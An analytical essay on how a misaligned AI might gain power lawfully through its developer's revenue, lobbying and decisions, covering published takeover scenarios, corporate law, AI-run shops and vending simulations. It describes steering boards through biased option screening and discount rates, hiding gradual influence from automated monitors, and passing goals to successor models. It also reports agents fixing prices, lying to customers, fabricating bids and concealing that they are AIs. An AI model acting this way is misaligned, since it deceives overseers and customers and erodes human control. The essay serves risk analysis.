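# How a Misaligned AI Could Gain Power Through Its Developer's Wealth, Lobbying and Legal Rights

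## What would it mean for an AI to gain power through the company that built it?

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. In stories about dangerous AI, the system usually escapes from its makers or attacks them, but it might also gain power while staying inside the company that built it, through the company's revenue, assets, lobbying, contracts and lawsuits. Nobody has observed an AI take over through its developer in this way. The argument is about what could happen, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

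In a hypothetical case, an AI developer (a company that trains and sells the most capable general-purpose AI models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do) asks its own best model for advice on next year's budget. The model recommends more money for data centers and slightly less for the team that audits models. The finance chief could defend both choices to the board. A month later, the model compares two supplier contracts and recommends the one that is four percent cheaper and also gives AI agents wider access to the company's systems. It then drafts the company's comments on a proposed law, supporting every clause except the one on outside inspection. Over three years, it gives several thousand pieces of advice like these. A sensible human adviser might have given any of them, but nearly all the close calls left the company richer and the model harder to check. To notice this pattern, someone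 would have to collect the close calls and count how many went that way.

By then the developer has become an AI-run company. Its directors still sign everything, but AI systems in effect make the important decisions, no matter who holds the formal offices.

A company is useful for this purpose because it has legal personality, the status that lets it own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. When a developer buys a power plant, its shareholders do not own the plant. The company does, and it goes on owning the plant after every shareholder has sold out and every director has retired. The model has no such status and on this route does not need it, since the company does the owning and the model influences what the company does with what it owns. (Whether an AI could also hold formal control of a company is a separate legal question.)

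The better-known route to power is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to computers outside the developer's control. The escaped copy then has to find servers, pay for them and stay hidden. A model that steers its developer gets computers, electricity and money from the developer's budget, but it stays within reach of the people who can retrain, restrict or replace it.

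### Where the idea comes from

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described an early version of this idea in *Human Indignity* (2018). He drew on work by the legal scholars Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki, who argued that US company law already lets someone put an algorithm in charge of a company. Yampolskiy imagined a "malevolent corporation" whose software aims to subjugate or exterminate humanity "through legal means and political influence". It could turn wealth into political power, overwhelm opponents with lawsuits and treat fines as a running cost. It could also wait for its wealth to grow. By his figures, $1 million invested for 150 years at the past century's rate of return would become $1.6 trillion, before adjusting for inflation.

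Yampolskiy says that the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling permits unrestricted corporate donations to politicians, but the ruling freed independent spending on elections and left the ban on corporate gifts to federal candidates in place. His investment example implies a return of about 10 percent a year, and an investor who only matches the market gets richer only relative to people who spend their returns. The larger problem is that he doesn't consider a developer whose own product acquires a bad goal by accident and comes to influence the company's decisions. In his scenario, someone writes the hostile goal into the software and gives it control of the company.

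In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asked what AIs no smarter than people could do if there were enough of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer of the first human-level AI could use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky put that at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and multiply until their economy was at least as big as the human one. He says AIs that mostly behave themselves would see their numbers and power grow, but he treats this as a period of waiting, and his scenario ends with AIs using weapons and open force. The company is mainly a hiding place in his scenario, where AIs fake the signs of profitable work while using its servers as a headquarters, whereas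 AIs that gained power through their developer would do real profitable work.

Paul Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to fellow researchers, described a world in which AIs already run factories, data centers and most investment firms and handle complicated litigation. People can no longer follow much of the reasoning behind what happens, so they judge an AI's proposals by their results. He thought a lone misbehaving system would usually fail in such a world because other AIs would oppose it or report it. He worried about correlated failure, in which the most advanced systems share a flaw, behave well while takeover looks hopeless, and all turn at once when it looks feasible. He called his conclusions speculative and put them at "tens of percent". The talk explains well how people come to hand over decisions, but it gives no special role to any one company.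 It also contains an objection to every scheme that does, since the AIs of rival firms would be watching.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine internal deployment, the use of an AI system exclusively by the company that developed it. They worry most about scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. In their main example, a developer tells an AI to improve AI research. The AI cuts the cost of training to a third, and the impressed developers give it more resources and autonomy. When ethics reviews and legal questions slow it down, it finds quiet ways around them. This produces results, which are rewarded, so the habit strengthens. Eventually the system has enough computing power and access that it could "covertly establish control over the AI company itself". A footnote adds that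 people might see the system's growing power as natural and beneficial.

This comes closest to gaining power through the company, but most of the steps in between are security breaches: hidden copies, hacked administrator rights and altered monitoring. Another footnote excludes misleading strategic advice to a company's leadership, so the report doesn't cover the budget, the contract or the draft comments in the invented case.

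### Four conditions

None of these works states the argument for the company route in full. Assembled from their parts, it needs four things to be true together:

1. The AI has a goal that long-term power would serve.
2. The AI has real influence over what the company decides.
3. The goal persists from one version of the model to the next.
4. The company grows faster than owners, rivals and governments can check it.

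The usual argument for the first condition is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that systems with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, such as getting money and computing power and not being switched off. Stix and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to write a novel, climb a mountain or start a company, and who needs resources and free time in every case. The hypothesis does not establish how far into the future a trained system's goals extend. Christiano allowed for systems whose goals would be met by controlling one computer for thirty seconds, and a system like that reveals itself through a small, local failure. A system would have reason to spend ten years enriching a company only if its goals extended at least that far ahead. Researchers have seen models scheme, but incompetently and in controlled settings, which falls short of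 a ten-year plan.

Influence over decisions is easier to picture, because executives hand it over for ordinary reasons. In a remark cited by Stix and colleagues, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that he now thinks with AI and works with his colleagues. Advice is still some way from control, because an executive can ask a second model or a person, or do the opposite of what the AI suggests. It comes closer to control as the company makes more decisions than anyone has time to check, and this happens fastest at a company where the advice keeps turning out well.

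The plan fails if any one condition fails, so it can be unlikely to succeed even if each condition is fairly likely. If four independent conditions each had a 50 percent chance, all four would hold about 6 percent of the time. That figure only illustrates the arithmetic, and the conditions are probably not independent. A company that profits from its AI's advice will take more of it, so the AI's influence increases as the company grows. The fourth condition is the most disputed, and the disagreement extends to whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world economy.

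### Why such an AI might keep to the law

An AI that disregards its developers' wishes has no obvious reason to respect the law for its own sake, but it might still find that lawful means work better. Christiano points out that when people catch an AI misbehaving and train against it, the AI may learn to behave well, or it may learn which kinds of bad behavior people catch. An AI that learns the latter has reason to avoid theft and hacking, because somebody will eventually recognize them as misconduct. Higher profits for the developer raise no alarm, and the people best placed to question them receive bonuses when profits rise.

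The other advantage is legal protection. If an AI diverts company money to a secret account, the company can take it back as soon as it finds out, with help from the police. If the AI instead helps the company earn the same sum, the law protects that money from thieves, rivals and, to some extent, governments.

The law protects the company's property for the company, so the board can use the same property rights to switch the model off. The company's assets add to the AI's power only while the company follows the AI's advice. Lawful business also leaves accounts, contracts and lobbying disclosures that an investigator can read years later. It is also slow, which is a serious drawback for an AI model with a short working life.

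### Models do not last long

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April 2026, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains* (2026). GPT-5.4 had come out only seven weeks earlier, 9to5Mac noted. By September, OpenAI had scheduled GPT-5.5's removal from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for October 14, less than six months after its release, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. Outside developers who connect their own software to the model keep access.

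Anthropic retires models more slowly. Its *Model deprecations* page shows that it retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, one year after the model's version date. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, but a model cannot advise anyone while its weights are only in storage.

A company takes years to build factories, win lawsuits and change laws. If a developer replaces its models once a year, a ten-year plan has to survive about ten handovers from one model to the next. If the goal behind the plan had a 90 percent chance of surviving each handover, it would survive all ten about one time in three. With two replacements a year, the chance would be about one in eight. The 90 percent is made up, and the real number could be far lower, because developers change the data and training methods between versions and test each new version for bad behavior.

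The standard reply is that AIs increasingly help to build their successors. Stix and colleagues describe a loop in which each model does research that leads to a more capable one, which then takes over the research. A scheming model could use this role to alter the training of the next. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report about human plotters, describes how loyalties might be passed on in this way. A chief executive could order an AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive, that generation would do the same to the one after it, and so on. Forethought cites experiments with "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, as proof of concept.

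The evidence doesn't fully support this reply. A model could write much of the code for a training run without choosing what the run teaches. In the chain of events Forethought describes, a person with authority over the whole project gives the order. A scheming model would have to act without that order and get past whatever review the company still performs. It would also face a problem its own developers failed to solve, since they tried to give a model particular goals and it ended up with different ones.

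Faster research would both help and hinder a misaligned AI. Stix and colleagues calculate that if AI labor raised the yearly gain in the efficiency of training methods from threefold to ninefold, a year's progress at the old pace would take six months. Models would then do more of the work on their successors, and people would have less time to inspect it, but the AI's goals would also have to survive more handovers from one model to the next.

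Perhaps no handover between models is necessary. If the training method itself produces the flaw, each new model will have it without help from the last, much as Christiano expects many systems to share a flaw at one time. But models that share a flaw may not share a goal. If two models each seek power for their own ends, they are competitors, and the older one has little reason to spend its few months enriching a company for the newer one's benefit. The argument that no handover is needed works best if successive models would want the same state of the world, whichever of them brought it about. Whether training tends to produce such goals is an open question, and this condition looks the least secure of the four.

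### Two outcomes that look similar

From the outside, an AI-run company could be hard to tell from one whose human chief uses obedient AI to seize power. Forethought is mainly concerned with the second case. There the goal is the executive's, and the continuity problem mostly disappears because the executive stays in place and gives each new model the same orders. The two cases can also overlap. A leader might attempt a coup with AI systems that only appear obedient, and Forethought thinks such a coup could succeed until the AI systems took power themselves.

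The other related idea is gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI scheming. They think economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and, less visibly, because these systems need people to do the work. Payments for labor have made up around 60 percent of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending, which people fund mostly from their earnings, makes up about 70 percent.

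If AI replaces most human labor, people lose the second support and much of the first. As wages disappear, so does people's power to steer the economy through what they buy. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to look after its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil. Companies spend part of their new wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, which brings them more wealth. At each step, someone gains by going along with the change, and firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people grow richer but have little say, from a worse one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or other necessities.

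One objection is that people would see this coming and stop it. A legislature can bind every firm in the country at once, even if competition keeps any single firm from holding back. Kulveit and colleagues answer that states compete with each other too, and that a government that hands out AI-generated wealth gains power over its voters. Their answer is convincing for military rivals but less so for the early years, when governments still depend on taxes from human work and voters still have leverage.

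If a developer lobbies against outside inspection on the advice of its own model, the model may be pursuing a hidden goal, or the company may be responding to competitive pressure. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI companies already have a profit motive to resist some regulation, so the lobbying alone does not show whether the model has a hidden goal. The two problems also need different remedies. Correcting the model's goal would end a scheme but leave the competitive pressure in place, which is why Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. That pressure could also help a scheming model. If companies had already delegated budgets, contracts and lobbying to AI to keep up with competitors, a misaligned model could have influence over those decisions as soon as it was deployed.

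## Could an AI run a company, in law and in practice?

No AI can legally sit on the board of an ordinary US company. This limits an AI less than it might seem to, because company law mostly determines who may hold office and who is responsible for decisions, and places relatively few limits on how those people make them.

### Who can act for a company

A company can only act through people. Its shareholders elect directors, who make the largest decisions together as a board and appoint officers such as the chief executive and the finance chief. Officers run the business and sign most of its contracts. They also authorize employees and outside agents to make commitments for the company. An agent can sometimes bind the company without permission if the company has given outsiders good reason to think she has it. For example, if a purchasing manager has ordered servers from the same supplier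 for years, her employer will usually have to pay for her next order even if her boss has privately told her to stop.

Delaware's version of these rules matters most because most Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, as the lawyers' guide *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) notes. Anthropic and OpenAI are also incorporated in Delaware.

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts the "business and affairs" of every corporation under the direction of its board. Section 141(b) requires each director to be a "natural person", which means a human being, so shareholders could not elect an AI even if they all wanted to. A company's charter may move some of the board's powers elsewhere, but only to a "person or persons", and the law does not count an AI system as a person of any kind. Section 142, on officers, leaves out the word "natural". A lawyer might therefore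 argue that one company could serve as an officer of another, but the argument wouldn't help a piece of software. (The scheme that Yampolskiy took from Bayern and LoPucki depends on a different type of company, which may be able to do without human members.)

Software can still commit a company to a deal. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two computer programs can form a contract even if nobody at either company looked at it. The law generally treats such a program as a tool of the company that uses it. If an AI purchasing agent orders ten thousand chips, the company owes the money whether or not the AI held an office.

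### What directors still have to do

Section 141(a) gives the board, not the stockholders, the power to manage the company. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a law-school text, calls it perhaps the most important provision in corporate law for that reason. A board can delegate much of this power, but it still has a duty to oversee how that power is used. Delaware's courts set out that duty in the *Caremark* case of 1996 and later extended it to officers. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or if they set one up and then deliberately ignore it.

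In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let a lawsuit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board seemed to have no system of its own for monitoring food safety. The equivalent at an AI developer might be a board that gets no regular reports on what the company's models are deciding. The legal standard is low, and a board with a committee and a monthly report would probably meet it, even if an AI wrote the report.

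Directors also get legal protection under Section 141(e) when they rely on reports from the company's officers, employees or committees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. An AI model is none of these, so a director who took advice directly from one might lose the protection. If the finance chief reads the same advice, signs it and sends it to the board, it becomes an officer's report. Companies therefore have a reason to put a person's name on AI work, which makes it harder to tell later whether the person or the AI did the analysis.

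Delaware's courts expect directors to inform themselves before making decisions. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the agreement. A year later, Delaware's lawmakers responded by allowing companies to shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, and large companies commonly do so. At such a company, a director who only skims an AI-written memo may be embarrassed but probably won't have to pay large damages.

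### A scale of control

Since the formal offices reveal so little, it is more useful to ask how much of each decision the AI makes:

1. The AI drafts. A person has decided what to do, and the AI writes the contract or memo.
2. The AI recommends. It compares options and favors one, and a person chooses.
3. The AI decides, subject to sign-off. Its choice goes ahead once a person approves it, and people nearly always do.
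4. The AI decides alone. People find out afterwards, if they find out at all.

A company can be at different levels for different tasks. It might let an AI set prices alone but only draft letters to regulators. Delaware's rules limit the company to level three for anything the law reserves for the board, but a sign-off can involve anything from careful review to almost none. A manager who has to review 300 proposals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If she hasn't rejected one all year, the AI is close to deciding alone.

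Level two can be misleading as well, because whoever selects the options can steer the person who chooses between them. Suppose a developer needs electricity for a new data center and asks its model to find a power company to buy. The model screens forty companies and sends the board a memo about three. One faces a serious pollution lawsuit, and another costs twice what the developer can borrow. The third owns a gas plant, costs $2 billion and should bring in $200 million a year for twenty years. In the memo, the model discounts future income at 7 percent a year, which makes the plant worth about $2.1 billion today. At 9 percent, a rate an accountant could defend just as well, the plant would be worth about $1.8 billion and the purchase would lose money.

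An AI model could steer a company's directors into buying a gas plant even if they asked good questions all afternoon, nobody forced them, and everything in the memo they read was true. Before they met, the model could have dropped 37 other companies from consideration and picked a discount rate that made the plant look like a bargain. One of those companies might have owned a cheaper plant but insisted on keeping AI agents out of its control room.

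The board could protect itself by asking for the full list of forty and for the value at several discount rates, or by having a second team repeat the search. A company might well do that for a $2 billion purchase, but it won't for the thousands of smaller choices it makes each month, so a model could probably steer those more easily.

### Where AI developers are now

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in November 2025 "shame on me" if OpenAI did not become "the first big company run by an AI CEO". In July 2026, he said on another podcast that people "don't really want an AI CEO", as The Next Web reported. His reason was that the world wants to know which person is responsible for a company's decisions.

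That reason concerns accountability and has little to do with whether an AI could do the work. It is consistent with an AI running the company while a human chief executive answers for its decisions. Altman has spent a year softening his boldest predictions, according to The Next Web, so neither remark is a good guide to what OpenAI will do.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that the AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. This is AL4 on a scale by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL4 or at AL3, where AI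 does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

This work falls mostly at level three on the scale of control, where a person picks the task and accepts the result, and the AI makes many of the choices in between. Anthropic worked out the figure itself from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude in effect helped to rate its own share of the work.

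The same announcement indicated how much of this work people can see. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checked each action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

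No staff could read a billion decisions, so some automatic monitoring is necessary. It works best against actions that are wrong in themselves, such as deleting a log or stealing a password. Anthropic says its monitoring should also catch behavior that develops gradually across several agents. That would include steering a company through many decisions that could reasonably go either way, but people who read 50 transcripts a week have few chances to find out whether the monitors can catch it.

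Running a company takes much more than leading research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged in May 2026. A coding task usually comes with a clear aim, and a test shows within hours whether the code works. A ten-year electricity contract has no such test. The other side bargains, the lawyers disagree, and nobody knows for years whether the price was good. Anthropic's index doesn't measure who makes such decisions. It also measures the amount of work rather than its importance, and the hour a person spends choosing a research direction may matter more than the month that agents spend following it.

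The figure may matter more for whether a goal could last from one model to the next. A model that led a quarter of the research would have influence where it is most useful for passing on a goal, even if the model had no say over the budget.

### A shop in an office lunchroom

The best evidence about whether an AI can run a business comes from much smaller businesses. In 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude, named Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, stocked the shelves for a fee and secretly acted as the wholesaler. Anthropic gave Claudius web search, an imitation email tool and a Slack channel for talking to customers. Claudius could also keep notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

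Claudius lost money. Employees persuaded it to give discounts and to sell them tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while, it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second round went better. Claudius ran on newer models, could see what each item had cost and had an AI boss called Seymour Cash. The business mostly stopped having weeks with losses. The boss cut discounts by about 80 percent, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Requiring Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more than the boss did.

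Both AIs also wanted to sign a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for January delivery. An employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The law is obscure, but a company's lawyers are expected to know laws like it.

Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* did more damage when they tried the system in their newsroom. One of them showed Claudius a forged document about the shop's legal status and the minutes of an invented board meeting at which the directors had suspended Seymour's power to approve sales. The reporters eventually got Claudius to give away its entire stock, and the shop went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An AI that can't tell its real board from a fake one would struggle to run a company for years, because anyone with a convincing forgery could take the company away from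 it.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs then tried a full-sized shop. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month in San Francisco's expensive Cow Hollow neighborhood and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The company instructed Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to manage the shop and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened on April 10, 2026.

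Without help, Luna found painters and builders on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report. It also advertised for staff, interviewed candidates and hired two people. It did not always mention that it was an AI. When one applicant remarked that the camera seemed to be off, Luna replied that it had no face.

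Luna made the kinds of mistakes a forgetful human boss might make. It kept ordering candles. It also bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then offered them for sale, and its scheduling errors closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which cites *The New York Times*. Nothing in the shop, including a $28 mug with its logo, had a price tag, so customers had to pick up a phone and ask Luna.

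In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had lost track of the attendance policy it had written, and someone had to remind it (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). At Andon's café in Stockholm, another agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

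By late April, the San Francisco shop had lost about $13,000. Luna calculated that it needed to make about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day, and two full-time workers at the reported $22 to $24 an hour cost about $260 more. Those two expenses already add up to about $500, so that figure must be what is left after paying for the goods, and sales would have to be well above it. In September, according to Slashdot, a reporter from the news site SFGate found no customers in the shop, which was still losing money fast.

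Luna told Sherwood News that it was the shop's "owner" and "de facto CEO". The second title is fair. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website written in Luna's voice, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, and most of them "happen without human input". When it gets stuck, it asks "the Board", meaning people at Andon Labs. Luna is therefore at level four for stock and prices. But it owns nothing and employs no one, as the law would lead one to expect. Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the two workers, with guaranteed pay, as Fortune (2026) reports. If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon sort out the wages.

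These results don't show that Luna is worse than a human manager. Many new shops lose money, and there was no identical shop run by a person for comparison. Andon's founders say they want to learn where AI managers fail rather than make a retail profit, but they also gain from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile at its investor Y Combinator, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". The company therefore has reasons to make its agents look capable, although the incidents with the eggs and the toilet seat covers suggest that it doesn't hide their failures.

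A shop is also far simpler than an AI developer, which has thousands of employees, billions of dollars in contracts and several governments to deal with. An agent that loses track of its own attendance policy couldn't manage all that alone, but it might not have to. A developer already employs people who know basic facts about the workplace, and much of its business consists of text and code, which models handle better than physical stock. An AI that only had to influence the decisions of competent people would need less skill than one that had to run everything, but those people would also be in a position to notice its influence.

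### Cartels in a simulated vending business

Andon also built a simulation, because real shops are slow and can't be rerun. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. It goes bankrupt after missing ten days of payments. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so a model that loses track of what it is doing scores lower.

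Scores have risen quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged $5,478, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then made $8,017, according to Inc. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* compares such scores with a "human baseline" of $63,000, which is Andon's estimate of what a good strategy could earn, not a result from human players. Opus 5 earned about 18 percent of that amount. The newer models can keep a simple business going for a simulated year, but they miss most of the profit available.

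The models' methods of making money have attracted more attention than the amounts they earned. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3 and congratulated itself on the result. It sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this months later, according to Futurism. When competitors ran short of stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup. It also lied to customers about paying refunds.

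Andon Labs found similar conduct in two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, from May 2026, found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, but had dropped the other habits. It fixed prices knowingly, and when it held back, it seemed to do so more out of concern for the consequences than on principle. It also earned less. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had behaved much better than Opus 4.7 in the same simulation.

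Two weeks later, the trend reversed. Anthropic's Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices, and it made up a cheaper offer to pressure a supplier. It was the only model to propose fixing prices in an Arena round against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations that Andon uses internally.

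In July, Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a simulated vending contest. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and then sold below it. It won with about $7,400. Opus 5 came second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Several news reports gave Opus 5's score in this contest as $11,182, but it earned that sum playing alone. Opus 5 also fabricated bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Both findings could be right, since a model might be honest in most ordinary work and still cheat when it competes for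 money.

One objection is that the models may have known that none of this was real. People lie in board games without being dishonest in business, and the agents did know that their rivals were AIs. Andon's co-founder, quoted in *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, replies that this comparison is shaky because it is less clear that a model reliably separates a simulation from the real world. The objection also applies to good behavior, since a model that suspects a test might behave well for that reason alone, and Opus 4.8 showed signs of recognizing the simulation too.

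Andon had also told the agents to do whatever it took to maximize their bank balance, which an agent could reasonably read as permission to use aggressive tactics. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 worked toward the same score and cheated less, so the instruction can't fully explain the cheating. Companies also tell managers to maximize profit and still expect them not to fix prices. Andon could test how much the instructions mattered by repeating the runs with an added instruction to obey competition law. If the cartels disappeared, the problem would be mostly careless instructions. If they continued, a company couldn't rely on its instructions to keep such an agent within the law.

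This conduct would hinder a misaligned AI that hoped to gain power lawfully. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and cartels are hard to keep secret because any member can report the others or cheat them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. A company whose AI kept forming cartels would soon be under criminal investigation. Opus 4.8's apparent concern for consequences is closer to what such a plan would need, and is also harder to tell from honesty.

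None of the cheating is good evidence of a hidden goal. The agents had orders to make money, and they lied and colluded to do so. Some wrote out their plans in plain language where Andon's staff could read them. Profit-seeking explains even Fable 5's scheme to make a rival dependent on it as well as a desire for power does, because the scheme would have raised Fable 5's bank balance.

A hidden goal would be easier to detect if pursuing it cost the business money. An experimenter could have an agent choose repeatedly between a cheaper supplier and a more expensive one whose contract gave the agent wider access to the company's computers. An agent pursuing only profit would choose the cheaper supplier unless the access helped it earn more. If the agent kept paying extra for access that didn't help the business, profit would not explain its choices.

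## How fast could the company's money grow, and what could it buy?

AI agents that have run businesses alone have either earned a few thousand dollars in simulations or lost real money. The companies that build the models earn billions of dollars, and their sales have grown extremely fast. If a misaligned AI steered one of these companies, the AI's power would depend partly on how long that growth lasted and how much of the money the company could freely spend.

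### The revenue record

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, which required it to publish a prospectus containing its accounts. Until then, outsiders had relied mostly on its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A shop that sells $10,000 of goods in December has a run rate of $120,000, regardless of its sales in the other eleven months.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, then reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The IPO prospectus gave investors their first audited accounts, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* had said in June it would. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term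 compute*, notes that the 2026 accounts are unaudited.

OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its figures are less certain. Its finance chief gave run rates of $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that the figure was close to $70 billion. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, the *Financial Times* then put it near $50 billion, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion only by the end of the year.

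The lower figure looks right. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50 percent more than in the second quarter, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. If revenue grew steadily at that rate, September's would be about $3.8 billion, or roughly $45 billion annualized.

| Company and period | Figure | Who states it | Audited? |
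|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million revenue | Anthropic, in its prospectus | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion revenue | Anthropic, in its prospectus | Yes |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion revenue | Anthropic, in its prospectus | No |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion revenue | Anthropic, in its prospectus | No |
| Anthropic, end of October 2026 | $81 billion run rate | Anthropic, in its prospectus | No |
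| OpenAI, 2024 | $6 billion run rate | OpenAI's finance chief | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over $20 billion run rate | OpenAI's finance chief | No |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Near $50 billion run rate | *Financial Times* | No |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10 billion revenue | One unnamed person, to Bloomberg | No |

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month raises the figure a lot. The run rate can also include money from customers who Anthropic later finds broke its rules, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). Anthropic estimates that such customers supplied 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue. They probably include rival developers who train their own models on Claude's answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus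 by the head-spinning numbers*.

The two companies have also counted revenue differently in the past. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20. The developer might record $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, or it might record $80 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way, but its reported revenue is a quarter higher under the first method.

### Extending the trend

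Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. By the end of July 2026 it had reached $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters. Over that period, it doubled about every two and a half months.

World output was about $118 trillion last year, according to World Bank figures cited by Mint. Ten more doublings would take $65 billion to about $67 trillion, and the eleventh would take it past world output. At the pace of early 2026, this would happen in the autumn of 2028. (Revenue and output are slightly different measures. Output leaves out what businesses pay each other for supplies, so the world's total sales are larger than its output.)

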